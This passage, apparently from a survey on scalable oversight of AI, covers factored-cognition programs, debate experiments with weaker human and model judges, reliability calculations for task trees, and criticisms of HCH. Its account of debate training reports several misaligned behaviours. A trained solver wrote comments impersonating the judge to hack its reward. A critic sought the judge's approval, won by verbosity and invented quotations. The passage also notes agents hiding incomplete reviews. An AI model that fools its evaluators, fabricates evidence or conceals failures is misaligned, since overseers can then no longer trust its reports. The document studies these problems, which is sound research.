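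The original program picked the most relevant paragraph of a paper, then prompted the model to answer from it or to state that the excerpt did not mention the answer. On the question about adherence to treatment, 80% of the errors were false reports that the paper did not mention it. In all 51 of these cases, the program had picked a paragraph without the answer. The model's output was correct for that paragraph, but the program applied it to the whole paper. The developers fixed much of this problem by running the model on every paragraph and measuring the probability it assigned to the sentence saying that the answer was missing. They then kept the paragraphs where that probability was lowest.

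This is encouraging evidence that people can find and repair a faulty step when they can see the steps. But the developers could always check against the right answers, so the work does not show that supervising steps is enough when nobody knows the answer. Ought expected training on results to perform better unless developers got much better tools for supervising steps. The automatic checkers that spread in 2025 mostly reward results.

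### Debate before a weaker judge

In debate, two models argue over an answer, and a weaker judge, a person or another model, decides which one is right. Researchers usually compare this with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) review earlier debate experiments in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. When Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) removed the debaters' exclusive access to the text, debate no longer consistently beat letting the judge answer directly, but it did beat consultancy, in which a single model advises the judge. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), however, the consultant in such experiments had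 to defend a wrong answer half the time, which makes consultancy look worse than advice from a model that may choose its own answer.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model solve a programming or logic problem and argue for its own solution. A critic chose whether to agree or disagree, and a judge decided whether the solution was right. The researchers scored the judge's verdicts with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Adding a critic raised the score by 7 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models and had no measurable effect for the other two. The gains came mostly from rejecting wrong solutions. Further rounds of rebuttal after a single independent critique made no measurable difference.

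Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge also checked the critic's claims. In the two critic-judge pairs without a gain, judges checked far less after hearing from a critic and tended to summarize the critic's view as if it were testimony. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

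Carro and colleagues measured judges' accuracy before and after debates about little-known scientific and technological developments, with Claude Opus 4.5 on both sides. The results for people and for three of the model judges were:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

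The decline for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance. People who questioned a single consultant did not improve, with accuracy going from 51.3% to 48.8%. Debate produced a real but modest gain for people, since guessing between two answers would give 50%. The researchers chose participants so that about half began with a false belief about the topic.

### Training the debaters

Those experiments used finished models, but in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate as a source of reward during training. They trained a Gemini model to solve difficult mathematics problems while a smaller, fixed Gemini model judged its answers. The researchers knew the correct answers but did not use them in training. In the baseline, the judge saw only the solution. In the debate version, the model being trained also played a critic, which earned the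 share of the judge's votes that the solver lost.

The baseline's accuracy soon began to fall while its rewards kept rising. About 30% of the way through training, some 90% of its solutions contained comments written to look as if they came from the judge or the critic. With debate, the judge remained reliable for much longer and accuracy stayed high. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% with training on the correct answers. The lasting reliability matters more than the two-point gain in peak accuracy, because developers often cannot measure accuracy and so cannot tell when to stop training.

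The critic also learned to seek the judge's approval. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and it often did so early in training but rarely by the end. In preliminary runs without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length, which the judge favoured. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply partly made up for the weaker judge. Kenton and colleagues conclude that critics will probably learn to fool the judge unless developers restrict them, and that mathematics may be an easier case than questions of judgment.

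### What a tree needs from each node

Debate and supervised steps are both attempts to catch a bad answer before something else depends on it. A small calculation shows why that matters. Suppose a question splits into ten sub-questions, all of which must be answered correctly, and each node is right 95% of the time. If errors are independent, the whole answer is correct with probability

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

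Without checks, even a small tree needs each node to be right about 99.5% of the time for the whole to be right 95% of the time. Checks can partly make up for less accurate nodes, as the following cases show. In the cases with a second attempt, the node above asks again whenever a node reports a failure, and the new attempt also has a 95% chance of success. In the voting cases, three copies answer each yes-or-no sub-question and the majority wins.

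| Check on each node | Node's answer right | All ten right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 60% |
| Second attempt, every failure reported | 99.8% | 98% |
| Second attempt, one failure in five reported | 96.0% | 66% |
| Vote of three, independent errors | 99.3% | 93% |
| Vote of three, four-fifths of errors shared | 96.0% | 66% |

When a failure is hidden, most of the benefit of a second attempt is lost, because the node above has no reason to ask for one. The one-in-five figure is roughly how often Smyth's agents admitted that a review was incomplete, though those agents were working alone. A model that has learned to look successful would be a poor node even if it were usually right, and adding a competent reviewer may not help if it also accepts a report because it sounds confident.

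Shared errors do more harm among copies that check each other than among the ten sub-questions. If all ten nodes failed on exactly the same occasions, the whole system would be right 95% of the time. In the last row, however, all three copies are wrong together on 4% of sub-questions, so even with a hundred more voters the whole system would be right only about 66% of the time.

Copies of a tuned model are likely to share errors because they learned from the same text and graders. Tuning can also make their answers less varied. Replacing them with copies of a base model, which is trained only to imitate text, would not make the copies independent, because they would still share their training text.

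Carro and colleagues found that enlarging a panel of model judges from three to seven did not significantly improve its accuracy under any procedure. They also gave some judges a true belief about the topic and others a false one, then let them discuss the debate. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, minority members who held the true belief gave up the right answer 16.5% of the time, while those who held the false belief switched to the right answer only 8.6% of the time. In panels drawn from five different models, minority members gave up the right answer 11.1% of the time and switched to it 27.8% of the time. Discussion raised the accuracy of these mixed panels from 58.3% to 64.3%, but did not help panels made up of copies of one model.

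Diversity may not be the whole explanation, since the mixed panels were more accurate from the start and their members also played different characters. Among people, a simple vote after the debate raised accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%, and discussion added nothing.

### Whether the problem splits at all

All of these calculations assume that correct parts make a correct whole. Critics of HCH think this assumption is the weakest part of the scheme, whatever its nodes are like. For example, two characters in a novel may fall in love through small signs spread over twenty chapters. Each sign may be too minor to include in a good summary of its chapter, so the final summary can leave out the romance even if every node does its job well. A detective story has a similar problem when an early detail matters only because of the ending.

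Simpler tasks provide some evidence of this. Reppert and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Press and colleagues in which a model that had answered every sub-question correctly still got the whole question wrong about 40% of the time, though better prompting lowered that rate. Ought's own placebo program is another example. Its developers split the task partly as they would have reasoned, by identifying each group in the trial and asking whether it received a placebo. But almost all the improvement in detecting placebos came from asking the same question about every paragraph. A keyword search was right 94% of the time, although it could describe the placebo in only 10% of cases.

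The critics also point to human organisations. A business owner knows what a contract should achieve, and a lawyer knows the law, but neither knows which facts the other is missing. An owner who is also a lawyer will often get a better contract than a separate owner and lawyer working together. HCH resembles a huge bureaucracy in which nobody thinks about anything for long, so it may lose insights that require one person to understand the whole problem.

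Defenders answer that some large decisions do divide well. To choose among hundreds of cities, copies of one person could each inspect a neighbourhood and pass their judgments up the tree. A tree can also use far more labour than any company could afford, and copies of one person need not compete for credit as employees do. Critics reply that even small companies whose staff share a goal struggle to tell which part of a project went wrong. People also tend to play down evidence against their own answers, and faithful copies would do the same.

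These are analogies, and Wu and colleagues leave open which tasks can be split. One test would be to have human experts fill every node of the tree and compare their result with that of a single expert who has plenty of time. If the tree did worse even though each expert answered well, better training of the nodes would not close the gap. Ought ran a similar test on a small scale, giving its model the right paragraphs on how well participants had kept to their treatment. Accuracy rose from 53% to 77%, so choosing the wrong paragraph had caused about half of the errors. Many of the remaining errors were in how much detail the model gave, but in some tasks the splitting was at fault because a paragraph was unclear without the text around it.
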